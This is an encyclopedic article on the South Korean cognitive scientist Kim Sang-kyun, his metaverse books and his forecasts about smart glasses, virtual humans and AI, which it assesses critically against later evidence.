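# Kim Sang-kyun: cognitive scientist and author of Metaverse

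## Training, university posts and public work

Kim Sang-kyun (김상균) is a South Korean cognitive scientist who teaches at Kyung Hee University's Graduate School of Business in Seoul. Cognitive science draws on psychology, computing and neuroscience to study how minds perceive, learn, remember and decide. Kim became known for *Metaverse*, published in December 2020, which its publisher promoted as the first book on the subject in Korea. He uses "metaverse" to mean the digital world in which people increasingly live, which includes social media, online maps and games as well as virtual reality. He has since turned to artificial intelligence, and he lectures to companies, civil servants and local residents.

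His name has several English spellings, including Sangkyun Kim and Kim Sang-gyun. He is easy to confuse with a different Sang-Kyun Kim, at Myongji University, who works on media standards for virtual worlds.

### Training

Kim has studied robotics, industrial engineering, cognitive science and educational engineering, according to Seoul Speakers Bureau, an agency that hires out lecturers. Industrial engineering is the design and improvement of systems of people, machines and processes. Educational engineering, which English speakers more often call educational technology, is the design of teaching methods and materials.

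Kim has a doctorate in cognitive science from Yonsei University in Seoul. *Hampyeong County Successfully Holds Academy*, a June 2025 report in The Asia Business Daily on a lecture he gave in the rural county, lists the same degree. Neither account is strong independent evidence, because the agency sells his lectures, the county was publicising one, and both biographies probably draw on material Kim supplied. Still, a university employer could easily check a Yonsei doctorate.

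Industrial engineering leads to questions in cognitive science, because an engineer who wants to improve a production line or a training course soon needs to know why the people in it pay attention, what they remember and when they give up.

### From Kangwon to Kyung Hee

Kim's first known professorship was in the Department of Industrial Engineering at Kangwon National University, a state university in the north-east of South Korea. The best evidence for it is Kim (2019), an article published in the *Journal of Korea Game Society* in February 2019, which lists him as corresponding author and Kangwon as his university. He was therefore publishing on games from an academic post almost two years before *Metaverse*.

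He later moved to Kyung Hee and was a professor at its Graduate School of Business by August 2023, according to *Professor Kim Sang-gyun's Special Lecture*, The Asia Business Daily's announcement of a talk in Seoul's Dongdaemun district. The newspaper calls him only "professor", a title used in Korea for several ranks and kinds of contract.

The year of the move is uncertain. The undated profile from Seoul Speakers Bureau still lists him at Kangwon, and it includes his second metaverse book, which was on sale by March 2022 according to Librairie Coréenne's bookseller page, *Metaverse 2* (2022). If the agency kept the whole profile up to date, he changed universities between early 2022 and the summer of 2023. But it may well not have, since an agency has more reason to add a speaker's new book than to correct his employer, so he could have moved earlier.

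In June 2025, The Asia Business Daily listed Kim's course at Kyung Hee as "Metaverse Management". In January 2026, the same newspaper's *Gwangju Seo-gu to Host Academy Featuring AI Expert Professor Kim Sangkyun* listed it as "AI Business". He may have taught both at once, or the first announcement may have reused an old biography, so the two names do not prove that one course replaced the other. His public lectures turned to AI earlier, and his Dongdaemun talk in August 2023 was already about AI and the future of humanity.

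### Moving people's minds

Seoul Speakers Bureau sums up his research as "how to move human mind" and says he has pursued it for nearly 20 years. The profile seems to date from about 2022, which would put the start in the early 2000s. The phrase is promotional and vague, but it has a recognisable academic counterpart in gamification, the use of game elements such as goals, feedback and rewards in teaching, work or services.

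The German research institute bidt groups the typical elements under four headings:

- **Performance and progress:** points, levels, badges and challenges, which show people how far they have come.
- **Cooperation:** teams and shared goals, which make one person's success depend on another's.
- **Competition:** leaderboards and time limits.
- **Immersion:** stories, virtual characters and invented worlds.

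The purpose, according to the institute, is to strengthen motivation, enjoyment and learning, and through them to influence behaviour. A teacher might replace one final examination with a series of levels. Students attempt each level as often as they like, see immediately what they got wrong, and move on when they pass. The syllabus stays the same, but mistakes have less serious consequences than they would in a final examination.

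Kim's journal article, which the journal classified under game planning and design, won a prize in the Game Culture Forum's 2018 paper competition. It began as a talk that autumn at a joint conference of the Korea Game Society and a Korean society for the clinical use of games and play. The journal received the article in September 2018 and accepted it the following January, after a revision in November. The prize and peer review show that Kim took part in games research as a scholar, but they are weak evidence of his standing in the field.

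Kim explains how he thinks games affect people more clearly in his popular writing. In an extract from *Metaverse* on the bookseller Librairie Coréenne's page, he compares failure in the real and digital worlds. Someone who botches a project at work may lose a bonus, and a pupil with a bad grade faces criticism from parents. In a digital world, the same person loses nothing and is invited to try again. Kim argues that this kind of failure makes people keener to take on a challenge, which is the reasoning behind the repeatable levels in the example above.

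It is persuasive where a designer controls the consequences of failure, as in a classroom exercise or a single-player game. It fits other parts of the metaverse badly, such as social media, which Kim includes in the term. A humiliating post there has an audience and may leave a permanent copy.

Kim is aware that the same techniques can hold people against their interest. He writes that a person who posts on social media feels one reward when expecting a response and another when it arrives, and that the cycle does not end because the brain never has enough. He attributes the first reward to dopamine and the second to endorphins, which heavily simplifies the neurochemistry. Whatever the chemistry, feedback that keeps a student working on a hard problem can also keep a user scrolling, and a designer can use it for either purpose.

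### Advisers, clients and audiences

Kim does much of his work outside the university. Seoul Speakers Bureau lists him as an advisory professor at the Samsung Human Resources Development Institute, which trains the group's employees, and the National Human Resources Development Institute, which trains government officials. The Asia Business Daily also reported the post at the national institute in 2023, along with a directorship of the Game Culture Foundation, which promotes games as a form of culture. By 2025 the newspaper had also linked him to the Samsung Software Academy for Youth, which teaches programming to young jobseekers. In its January 2026 notice, the newspaper described his work for the national institute and Samsung's training centre as teaching about AI and the metaverse.

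The agency's profile is the only source for Kim's list of clients, which includes four business groups (Samsung, LG, GS and Hyundai) and three public bodies: the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety, the Korea Foundation for the Advancement of Science and Creativity, and the Korea Creative Content Agency, which supports industries such as games and broadcasting. According to the profile, all of these projects dealt with moving people's minds. The profile includes no dates, titles or results, so a "project" could be a long piece of research or a short consultancy. The list is better evidence of whom Kim has worked with than of what the work achieved.

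Some of the same companies appear in his writing. The contents page of *Metaverse*, which Librairie Coréenne reproduces, lists a chapter of proposals to individual Korean companies, including Samsung Electronics, Hyundai Motor and LG Chem. Nothing indicates that the companies paid for the ideas. But the overlap suggests that he was writing for managers who want to know what to do next. It also gives him a commercial interest in the subject, which is relevant when judging his forecasts.

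Kim also lectures to the general public. He spoke at the Korea International Travel Expo in 2021, and the Dongdaemun talk of 2023 was open to the first 200 residents who registered. In June 2025 he spoke to residents of Hampyeong, in the south-west, about how to navigate the age of AI, and in January 2026 the Seo-gu district of Gwangju booked him for a talk with nearly the same title. Local governments organise such series as a public service. They chose him partly because he explains difficult ideas through everyday cases, which the announcements from Hampyeong and Gwangju both stress. He has also appeared on television, in *The Rules of the Game*, a documentary about games on the educational broadcaster EBS, and in a programme about books on the cable channel tvN STORY.

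### Books

The main books, with the dates that booksellers and lecture notices support, are these:

- *Metaverse* (메타버스), December 2020
- *Game Humanity* (게임인류), 2021
- *Metaverse II*, 2022
- *Superhuman* (초인류), 2023
- *Humanoid*, no later than January 2026
- *The Era of AI × Human Intelligence* (AI×인간지능의 시대), no later than January 2026

In a notice promoting an event, The Asia Business Daily described the first, second and fourth of these books as bestsellers but gave no sales figures. Seoul Speakers Bureau says that one of his books has been published in the United States and that a large Chinese publisher had agreed to publish a translation.

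## Metaverse (2020): the book that made him known

*Metaverse* appeared on 18 December 2020, in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when video calls had replaced much of school and office life. In the prologue, Kim asks whether this "contactless" world really arrived so suddenly. According to the publicity for his next book, his answer is that it existed before the virus. *Metaverse* is 376 pages long (ISBN 9791189580575), and its Korean subtitle means roughly "the digital Earth, a world of things on the rise".

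The American novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word "metaverse" in *Snow Crash* (1992) for a virtual reality that people enter through goggles. It returned to the news in the autumn of 2020, which was excellent timing for a book on the subject. In October Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, told a conference that the era of the metaverse was coming, a remark quoted in the book's publicity. In November Roblox, a platform on which users build and play games, used the word in the papers for its stock-market listing. Song and Chung (2021), in *Explication and Rational Conceptualization of Metaverse*, trace the fashion for the term to these two companies. Both had a commercial interest in promoting the idea. Huang was promoting Omniverse, Nvidia's software for 3D design, so his remark is weaker evidence of a new era than the publicity implies.

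### The digital Earth

Kim uses "metaverse" broadly enough to include messaging apps. He explains that people's bodies stay on the "analog Earth" while their lives move to a digital one. One heading in the book describes 94.9 per cent of Koreans as immigrants to the "Kakao Universe", named after the company that runs the country's main messaging app.

Such a wide definition makes some large claims easy to defend. Kim writes that the companies dominating the digital world are outgrowing offline manufacturers and retailers, and that the metaverse is becoming the centre of the global economy. That is plausible if the metaverse includes Google and Amazon, but he could just as well have written "the internet". A manager who pictures avatars and goggles could easily mistake the claim for a reason to invest in virtual worlds.

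### Four types, with an example of each

Kim divides the metaverse into four types and sums up each in a formula.

Augmented reality lays digital images or information over a view of the physical world. Kim's formula for it is the real world plus fantasy plus convenience. One of his examples is Niantic, the American company behind *Pokémon Go*, whose players walk through streets while their phones show creatures standing in them. Kim compares the company to Kim Seon-dal, a trickster of Korean folklore who sold the water of a river he did not own. The comparison fits because Niantic uses the physical world for nothing and earns money from what it adds.

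Lifelogging means recording and sharing one's own life in digital form. Its formula is the real me, minus the me I would rather hide, plus an ideal me. In one example, a runner's phone records each run and the runner can share only the good ones, while Nike collects exercise records from all over the world. According to Puig Borràs (2022), in *Del “Being Digital” a “El metaverso. Un viaje hacia la Tierra digital”*, a review of the Spanish edition, Kim also asks who owns such data, which seldom belongs to the person who produced it.

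A mirror world is a digital copy of some part of the real one, with added efficiency and scale. Kim describes the Korean food-delivery app Baedal Minjok as a restaurant that does not cook. It lists a neighbourhood's restaurants, which still prepare the food, and lets a customer compare more menus in a minute than on an evening's walk. Kim applies the same idea to teaching on Zoom, which he expects to spread, but he says people must also meet and learn in person.

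Virtual worlds are invented places with their own settings and rules, where people act through avatars. The formula for them is a new world plus communication plus play. Kim's examples include the game *League of Legends* and its collaboration with the fashion house Louis Vuitton. According to Puig Borràs, the collaboration made commercial sense because the game drew more than eight million simultaneous players in 2019 and many younger people pay little attention to conventional media. Louis Vuitton could reach them inside the game.

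The boundaries between Kim's types are loose. He discusses Zepeto, a Korean app where users socialise through avatars, under augmented reality, and Minecraft, a building game, under mirror worlds. Minecraft fits that category when players copy real places, as students at the University of Pennsylvania and other colleges did when they rebuilt their campuses in it, but a player who builds an imaginary castle has made a virtual world. Kim's types therefore work better as a list of things people do than as a way to sort products.

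### Where the four types came from

The types are older than the book. The Acceleration Studies Foundation (ASF), an American organisation that studies the future of technology, published the same four in 2007 in a report called the *Metaverse Roadmap*. As Song and Chung explain, the foundation derived them from two scales. One runs from technology that adds to a real environment (augmentation) to technology that creates a new one (simulation). The other runs from the world around the user (external) to the user's own identity and behaviour (intimate). Crossing the two gives this grid:

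| | External | Intimate |
|---|---|---|
| **Augmentation** | Augmented reality | Lifelogging |
| **Simulation** | Mirror worlds | Virtual worlds |

The match is too exact to be a coincidence. It is less clear whether Kim credits the foundation. Puig Borràs presents the types as Kim's own, and ASF appears in neither that review nor the publicity and contents page at Librairie Coréenne. But reviews and publicity often leave out such sources, and Kim may acknowledge this one in the text or notes. He certainly added the formulas, the Korean cases and the psychology.

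### Two tests of the definition

Song and Chung, communication researchers at Kwangwoon University in Seoul, criticise the foundation's scheme but do not discuss Kim. They point out that the 2007 report is not an academic study, and they find that it has too little theory, loose definitions and many unverifiable forecasts. They object mainly that it describes the metaverse through its technology and neglects its intended users.

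They define the metaverse instead as an "extended reality" space, a term that usually covers augmented, virtual and mixed reality. The space should aim at human communication and allow both real and unreal experiences. They rate each service on communication (how fully it carries speech, gesture and other signals), experience (what people can do there, especially earning and trading) and realism (how real it feels). The Oasis, the fictional world of *Ready Player One*, scores high on all three, and Roblox scores medium. KakaoTalk, Kakao's messaging app, scores low on communication and realism but medium on experience. Its users can design and sell emoticons if Kakao approves them.

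The complaint about technology largely doesn't apply to Kim. His formulas are about what people want, such as convenience, play and a better version of themselves, and Puig Borràs reports his view that without philosophy and the humanities the metaverse would be a mere technological showcase. The idea of degrees does expose a weakness in his definition, which counts both someone who checks an online map twice a week and a teenager who spends every evening in Roblox as living in the metaverse, but gives no way to say that the teenager lives there more. Song and Chung's alternative also has problems, since it counts ordinary physical reality as a low-level metaverse, which makes it even wider than Kim's definition.

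Yoon Ki-young, a futures researcher and adjunct professor at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies, objects to loose definitions in *메타버스와 미래전략* ("Metaverse and Future Strategy", 2021). Drawing on Stephenson, he says a metaverse requires immersive technology, avatars and a shared platform. He calls Roblox and Zepeto "quasi-metaverses" because they run on flat screens, and he doubts that anyone can feel fully present in a world on a monitor.

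Yoon also suspected a bubble. Use of the word in books had peaked in 2008 and the number of academic papers in 2009, before both fell. By May 2021, when he was writing, public searches had reached a new high, but the equipment was still immature. Popular headsets showed about four million pixels to each eye, and he thought they needed about 16 million to match a computer screen. The famous successes did not impress him much either. The rapper Travis Scott had earned $20 million from a concert inside the game *Fortnite*, but the Korean group BTS had sold $44 million in tickets for an ordinary online concert.

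He doubted the boom and the companies then benefiting from it, but he still expected a mature, immersive metaverse before 2030. His doubts about the boom soon proved right. Lam (2022), in *'기회의 땅' 메타버스* ("Metaverse, 'Land of Opportunity'"), a report for the consultancy Deloitte, writes that the excitement began to cool in February 2022, when the share price of Facebook's parent company, Meta, plunged.

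Kim's text, written before either criticism, contains a reply of sorts. He argues that new metaverses will keep appearing as long as people like to play, and that nobody should dismiss the idea as a distant fantasy or a playground for the young. This is a good answer for the metaverse as he broadly defines it, since people do not give up maps and messaging when investors lose interest. It does not answer Yoon, because a love of play does not mean people will want to wear headsets. The broad definition also makes Kim's claim hard to disprove, since almost any popular new online service would count in his favour. He takes more of a risk when he imagines a single continuous metaverse in which people no longer move in and out of separate services, though he gives no date for it.

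### The psychology

Kim uses cognitive science to explain why people enter the metaverse. He describes augmented reality as a way to wake a "lazy brain". He argues that people discard most of the information that reaches them, so a good device summarises it and makes the important part stand out.

Kim describes the brain's appetite for responses on social media as endless, and he compares social media to the Skinner box, a laboratory chamber named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner. An animal in the box presses a lever to get food, and it presses most persistently when the food comes unpredictably. People who post a photograph similarly do not know who will respond. Kim's heading also calls the box a sanctuary for wounded brains, so he seems to see comfort in it as well as compulsion.

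The prologue's heading warns that people who reject the metaverse become rats addicted to morphine. This is probably an allusion to the "Rat Park" experiments of the 1970s, in which rats kept alone in bare cages drank more morphine than rats that lived together in a large, interesting enclosure. If so, Kim is reversing the usual worry about digital addiction by comparing the metaverse to the enclosure and life without it to the cage. The comparison assumes that life without the metaverse is isolating, which Kim needs to prove, since someone who spends less time online may have plenty of company.

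This is in tension with his own theory of reward. Puig Borràs reports that Kim thinks people enter virtual worlds for exploration, communication and achievement because analog life can never satisfy them completely. But their brains work the same way in a virtual world. If no amount of reward is ever enough, a digital world can offer more chances to pursue satisfaction without bringing it any closer.

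Kim is more persuasive about identity. A student may be shy in an auditorium, frank in an anonymous chat room and kind to a stranger in the comments under a video. Kim regards all of these selves as real, and the true self as their sum. This view fits ordinary experience better than the idea that online behaviour is a mask. It also means people remain responsible for what their avatars do.

### Advice to companies, and warnings

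Some of Kim's ten proposals to Korean companies are for advertising. He suggests that Samsung Electronics place its products in the game *Cyberpunk 2077*, that the ice-cream maker Binggrae build a palace in Roblox, and that the brewer Kooksoondang open a tavern in *GTA Online*. He also suggests that the cosmetics company Amorepacific sell digital make-up. Other proposals concern the companies' main work, such as a digital laboratory for SK Biopharmaceuticals and a chemical plant in the metaverse for LG Chem.

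The industrial ideas have a stronger basis than the game proposals. Engineers already used "digital twins", digital copies of machines or buildings, to predict faults and test changes. Song and Chung date the concept to work by NASA in 2010. A copy of a chemical plant can be useful even if the public has no interest in the metaverse, while a palace in Roblox needs visitors. The game proposals also depend on particular titles. *Cyberpunk 2077* had been on sale for only eight days when the book came out, so Kim must have recommended it before he knew how players would receive it.

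The next chapter, "The metaverse is not paradise", is about the dangers. Its topics include aggression, the power of Amazon, the ownership of digital goods and whether AI characters should have rights. Kim accepts that people may go online to rest from their troubles, but he does not want them to forget reality, on which the metaverse depends. Otherwise, the chapter seems to raise more questions than it answers. Puig Borràs describes its topics as ethical, legal, economic and psychological problems that the builders of the metaverse still have to solve.

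Kim's sharpest warning is about artificial intelligence. He writes that people created it in the hope of improving human life, but if only a few people own it, they could turn it against humanity and dominate everyone else. The danger in this passage comes from the owners, and an AI that obeyed them perfectly would make it worse. Yet Kim advises people to study the problems that AI causes in the metaverse before they rush to develop and sell it, rather than discussing ownership, for example through competition law or public control. A virtual world is a low-risk place to look for such problems, but it is an imperfect test because, by Kim's own account, failure has no consequences there. People with nothing to lose may behave very differently from people whose jobs or freedom are at stake.

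### "First in Korea" and a million readers

The "first in Korea" claim appears in publicity for Kim's second metaverse book on Librairie Coréenne's page. No earlier Korean book has been found, so the claim may be true, but only of books. Han (2008) had already discussed the concept in a Korean journal, in *A Study on Typology of Virtual World and its Development in Metaverse*, and Song and Chung cite a second Korean article from the same year. Kim brought the idea to general readers more than a decade after Korean scholars had taken it up. Publicity for a later title, also at Librairie Coréenne, says that he created the metaverse craze. Song and Chung's account, which centres on Nvidia and Roblox, gives little support to that claim.

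In the same publicity for the second book, the publisher claimed that *Metaverse* had reached one million readers, or about one South Korean in fifty, in less than fifteen months. It does not explain how it counted them and gives no sales figure. Readers can outnumber copies sold because families share books, libraries lend them, and companies pass them round the office. If three people read each copy, which is a guess, a million readers would mean about 330,000 copies, still a very large number for a business book. The Spanish edition, which Anaya Multimedia published in 2022, is firmer evidence that the book found an audience, but it does not show how large that audience was.

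## Metaverse II (2022) and his forecasts about artificial intelligence

*Metaverse II* came out on 2 March 2022, just as excitement about the metaverse was starting to cool. According to publicity on Librairie Coréenne's page, Kim wrote it to answer companies and readers who had asked him what they should prepare for. In 348 pages, he describes the world of about 2032. The first part covers theory, the second everyday life, and the third the future of fifteen industries, including finance, broadcasting and food. The publisher tells readers who find the theory dull to skip it and come back later, but the theory helps to show which of Kim's statements are predictions and which are hopes.

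### Two kinds of future

Kim distinguishes between exploratory and normative futures, terms he takes from futures studies. An exploratory forecast starts from the present and traces where current trends and possible shocks could lead. A normative forecast starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that would produce it. For example, projecting a city's traffic to 2032 is exploratory, while working out which streets to close first so that the centre is free of cars by 2032 is normative. Kim also separates futures to reach from futures to avoid.

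He often mixes prediction and hope. He writes that in ten years people will live in the metaverse through several avatars, so that a 50-year-old will be able to perform as a pop idol in his twenties and a teenager to run a business as a manager in her fifties. He calls this a world where people become what they dream of. A researcher could check in 2032 how many avatars people use, but the dream is a reason to want that future, not evidence that it will come.

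His other tool is the S-curve. A new technology usually improves slowly while engineers work out the basics, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a limit. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

P(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here P is the technology's performance at time t, L is the limit, k is the steepness of the curve and m is the time when performance reaches half the limit. The same curve can describe the number of users. When one technology levels off, another with a higher limit may overtake it, and Kim expects this to happen to the smartphone.

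The curve is much easier to draw afterwards than in advance, because long before the midpoint it looks almost exactly like exponential growth, and L is very hard to estimate from early figures. Early sales of a device that will replace the phone can look the same as early sales of one that only enthusiasts will buy. The S-curve gives Kim a reason to expect a successor to the smartphone, but it doesn't help him predict which device that will be.

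### After the smartphone

Kim divides the growth of the metaverse into three stages, according to how people enter it. In the first, they use services such as Zepeto, Roblox and Minecraft on computer and phone screens. In the second, they move to more immersive augmented reality (AR) and virtual reality (VR) devices. In the third, they use a brain-computer interface (BCI), which passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. One of his headings presents this last step as a choice between seeing the metaverse with your eyes and putting it in your head.

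The stages give Kim an answer to Yoon Ki-young, who had refused to count Roblox and Zepeto as full metaverses because they run on flat screens. Kim can accept that they are less immersive and still include them as a beginning. The stages also partly fill a gap in his 2020 definition, which gave no way to say that one person is further into the metaverse than another. But they rank people by their equipment rather than by how involved they are. A teenager who spends every evening in Roblox on a phone is still at the first stage, behind an engineer who has reached the second by wearing a headset for ten minutes a week.

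Kim's boldest forecast about devices is that AR glasses will replace smartphones, with phones and VR devices kept as accessories. He is more cautious about who will make them, and expects the winner among Meta, Google, Microsoft and Snap to be the company that improves its products gradually, sells them well to distinct groups of customers and prepares for sudden changes in the technology. This is reasonable advice for a manager, but it would describe almost any company that won.

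The best evidence on whether the forecast is proving accurate comes from *넥스트 메타버스* ("Next Metaverse"), the proceedings of a 2025 forum on the future of the metaverse held by Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute, a public research body. Lee Seung-hwan, a researcher at the National Assembly Futures Institute, told the forum that headset sales had fallen since the pandemic. Companies had spent years trying to make headsets lighter and cheaper, with more to do in them, but had not solved the problem. He saw the industry turning from VR to smart glasses that help people with tasks in the physical world.

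That is broadly the direction Kim predicted, since he had already given VR a supporting role. But his forecast that glasses would replace the smartphone is a much stronger claim. Phone makers still sell more than a billion handsets a year. The original Ray-Ban Meta glasses, among the best-known smart glasses, had a camera, speakers and an AI assistant but no display, and depended on a phone. So far the glasses have been an accessory to the phone, the reverse of what Kim forecast for 2032.

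Lee Se-hwan, a director of Formal Works, which develops command systems for the Korean military, told the forum that his company had tried Microsoft's HoloLens headset and found its interface and performance inadequate. The company preferred see-through glasses because soldiers can still see the battlefield if the battery dies. Until recently, users had to control the system with a tablet, which is impractical for someone holding a weapon. Language models now let them control the glasses by speaking naturally.

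Lee Se-hwan had once expected the technology to take about ten more years, but he now thought AI and better glasses would shorten the wait. He has an interest in saying so, and he admitted the work was still at the research stage. A naval academy professor in the audience said that motion sickness and a lack of proof that the systems worked were reportedly holding back larger orders. Still, the example suggests that people may first buy glasses for an assistant they can talk to, and start using the display later.

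BCIs are much further from ordinary use. In 2025 they were still mostly medical experiments, many of them for people with paralysis. Han Sang-yeol, a researcher at the institute, pointed to the neural band, a device that needs no surgery. It reads electrical signals from the muscles at the wrist, which lets a wearer give commands with small finger movements. If such bands work well enough, most people will have little reason to move to Kim's third stage.

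### The half-trillion-dollar forecast

Kim's publisher cites an unnamed "US report" to show how much money is at stake. The report forecast that AR and VR would add $537 billion to the American economy in 2030, up from $31.6 billion in 2020, and that related jobs would rise from 160,000 to 2.32 million. The source is probably *Seeing Is Believing*, a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC on what the two technologies could add to the world economy.

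The figures imply growth of about 33 per cent a year for ten years. If the contribution had only doubled by 2025, it would then have to grow by more than 50 per cent a year to reach $537 billion on time. Even that sum would be less than 3 per cent of the American economy, which is large for a new technology but hardly proof of the complete change promised in the publicity.

The publisher's figures are also too narrow to support its claim that the metaverse will shake every industry. They cover only AR and VR, while Kim defines the metaverse much more widely.

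Kim expected people to become less attached to cities, and the publicity suggests that they may one day dream of owning a data centre instead of a building. Data centres have since become a huge investment, mainly because of demand for AI rather than the metaverse, and would have been a better investment than land in a virtual world.

### Virtual workers, friends and spouses

Kim expects virtual humans, computer-made characters that look and behave like people, to become workers, friends and even spouses. He also discusses relatives and lovers who remain in digital form after they die, and the possibility of someone secretly copying a living person. Another heading refers to AI that has gained a body, which could mean a robot or an avatar.

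He discusses virtual influencers, the invented characters that advertise products on social media, in more detail. He thinks AI will let them learn from situations and act on their own to some extent. He also expects them to have "sub-characters", as Korean entertainers do when they perform under a second name with a different personality. This would let the owner of a successful character try something new without damaging the original brand. AI might also run a character based on a real celebrity.

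This separation may be less secure than Kim suggests. If an AI version of a singer insults a fan, the fan will probably blame the singer, who approved the character and earns money from it. In the first book, Kim himself describes a person's true self as the sum of all their selves. If so, a celebrity cannot easily disown one of those selves when it behaves badly.

The forecast about friends and spouses looks strong, partly because it had begun to come true before Kim made it. Replika, an AI companion app, had been available since 2017, and some users already regarded their companion as a romantic partner. ChatGPT appeared almost nine months after *Metaverse II* and made fluent conversation with a machine familiar to far more people. But most people talk to AI by text or voice on a phone or computer, with no shared virtual world and often no visible character. AI that does office work rarely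 has a face either. In 2025 Han Sang-yeol still expected digital humans to become widespread only in the medium to long term.

Kim seems to have been right about the appeal of artificial company but less so about its need for a body. A chatbot that is patient and available at any hour may be attractive enough without one. Heavy use of AI also does not show that people have accepted it as a friend, since someone can ask a chatbot for help every day and feel nothing for it.

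Kim expects avatars to change relations between humans too. He writes that appearance, age, gender, race and nationality will no longer matter in the metaverse. Yet he also defends people who buy expensive clothes and cosmetics for their avatars, asking critics whether everything people buy in the physical world is meaningful. This is a fair reply to the mockery, but it undermines his claim about appearance. People who pay to look good in a virtual world plainly think that looks matter there, and those who can't afford the clothes may be judged for it, so money could still divide people even if their physical bodies no longer did.

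Kim also argues that avatars create stronger bonds than text-based forums and blogs because people perceive one another physically and feel that they are in the same place. That may help strangers at a virtual concert, but members of a text forum for a rare illness may be much closer because they have something important in common. He also warns that technology that makes distant friends feel present can distance people from those they live with, so families may live separately in one house. This problem predates AR glasses, as teenagers already use their phones at family dinners.

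Kim is both hopeful and worried about education, too. In an ordinary classroom, the teacher walks around, talks and asks the questions. Kim thinks learners can do all this in the metaverse, so power will move from the teacher to them. However, freedom to move around a virtual room gives learners little of the teacher's power if the teacher still chooses the syllabus and gives the marks. Kim also asks whether only the poor will learn in the metaverse. The danger is that most children could end up in cheap virtual schools, while those whose parents can pay have human teachers.

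### Devices that read feelings

Kim describes a VR device, then in development, that would read its wearer's facial expressions. It could show the wearer's emotions on an avatar's face and recommend films or music to suit them. A game might give a player a free item when they seemed bored or disappointed, and encourage them to buy something when they seemed happy. Over time, these readings would become a lifelog of a person's emotions. Kim asks his readers whether they feel anticipation or fear about this.

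His game example is a good reason for fear. The company gives a free item to a player who is about to leave, and makes its sales pitch when the player is least likely to resist. It can make more money this way without improving the game. Kim suggested in the first book that social media is a Skinner box. If so, this game would be one that also measures the player's mood and uses it to choose the best moment for the next reward.

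Such devices may also misread emotions, since people smile when they are embarrassed and frown when they are concentrating. A game that mistook concentration for boredom would only annoy the player by interrupting at the wrong time, but an employer who made the same mistake could punish a good worker. The European Union has prohibited AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons, but the rule does not cover Kim's game.

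He expects an even fuller record if metaverse platform operators work with financial institutions. Together they would know what people do, where they are and what they want, and AI would analyse the data to offer each person suitable financial products. Kim concedes that companies could exploit the data commercially or invade people's privacy, but adds that it would also make life more convenient.

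A product can suit the company that sells it rather than the customer. A bank that knows someone is afraid of losing their home could use that data to offer a cheaper loan early, or to charge more because the customer is desperate. It matters most whether the customer can see the data, refuse to share it or go elsewhere, and convenience does not guarantee any of these.

Leaving might be especially hard in the world Kim describes. According to the publicity, people will come to see a metaverse platform as a new homeland, and its operators will have more influence than the largest shareholders of today's technology companies. His 2020 warning about a few people owning AI applies even more strongly here, because the same people could also control the place where everyone else works, shops and meets friends.

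### Whether Korea should lead

Kim ends the book by asking whether Korea must always be a "fast follower", a country that quickly copies what others have invented. He rejects the complaint that Koreans were making a fuss about the metaverse while the rest of the world was quiet, and says he would like them to make more fuss. The American technology giants grew for twenty years because they led the way in the internet and smartphones. Going first brings opportunities and risks, but Kim believes Korea can manage the risks, and he pictures Korean companies leading the world in the metaverse within ten years.

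This is mainly a vision of what should happen, and for consumer services it is going badly. Lee Seung-hwan told the 2025 forum that many Korean services had launched and failed. When SK Telecom closed its virtual world, ifland, people took it as a sign that the metaverse was finished. Meanwhile, Roblox, Minecraft and Fortnite had gained users, adopted AI and increased payments to creators. In Lee's view, Korea had lost at least the first round of the contest for a general consumer platform.

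His explanation partly supports Kim, because it suggests that ifland was a follower. He said ifland failed because it offered little that the established platforms did not, and it could not catch up with them. But enthusiasm for going first could not have helped much by 2022, when the three American and Swedish-born platforms already had huge audiences. LG did better with a narrower idea, a metaverse for children that concentrated on teaching English and reached two million users.

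Kim's industrial forecasts are better supported. He writes of carrying a factory in your pocket, and the Korean drug company Chong Kun Dang has built something close to it. Workers cannot move freely between rooms in a drug factory because medicines must not contaminate one another. In the company's virtual factory, they can train, inspect equipment and work with engineers abroad. The company also uses a digital twin to predict product quality.

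Running the real factory from a distance is harder. Hwang Ju-young, a director of the company, said regulators require it to test each new system in advance and then complete three production runs under real conditions. The rules also assign a worker to each room, so 50 rooms need 50 people even if someone elsewhere could control the machines. The company is considering a robot for each room that would stay and charge there. Hwang said the staff could no longer manage without the virtual system, but the big results had yet to come.

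Engineers now also train robots in virtual worlds, a use that Kim's account of avatars and experiences largely leaves out. A person wearing a VR headset can guide a robot through a task so that it learns the movements. Lee Seung-hwan thought that virtual space, once valued as a place where people play, had become valuable as a place where machines learn before they enter the physical world. He also thought the metaverse was becoming part of the background of life, and described a ride in a driverless taxi in Shenzhen whose screen showed a live simulation of the street as the car stopped for pedestrians and changed lanes.

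A passenger in a taxi may be living in a digital world, but not in the sense that made Kim's books exciting. His forecasts for 2032 have more than five years left, and the useful tests are the narrower ones, such as whether people leave their phones at home because they are wearing smart glasses.

Since 2022, Kim has written further books and lectured on AI, but the available notices contain little of his reasoning about work, education, human abilities or risk.
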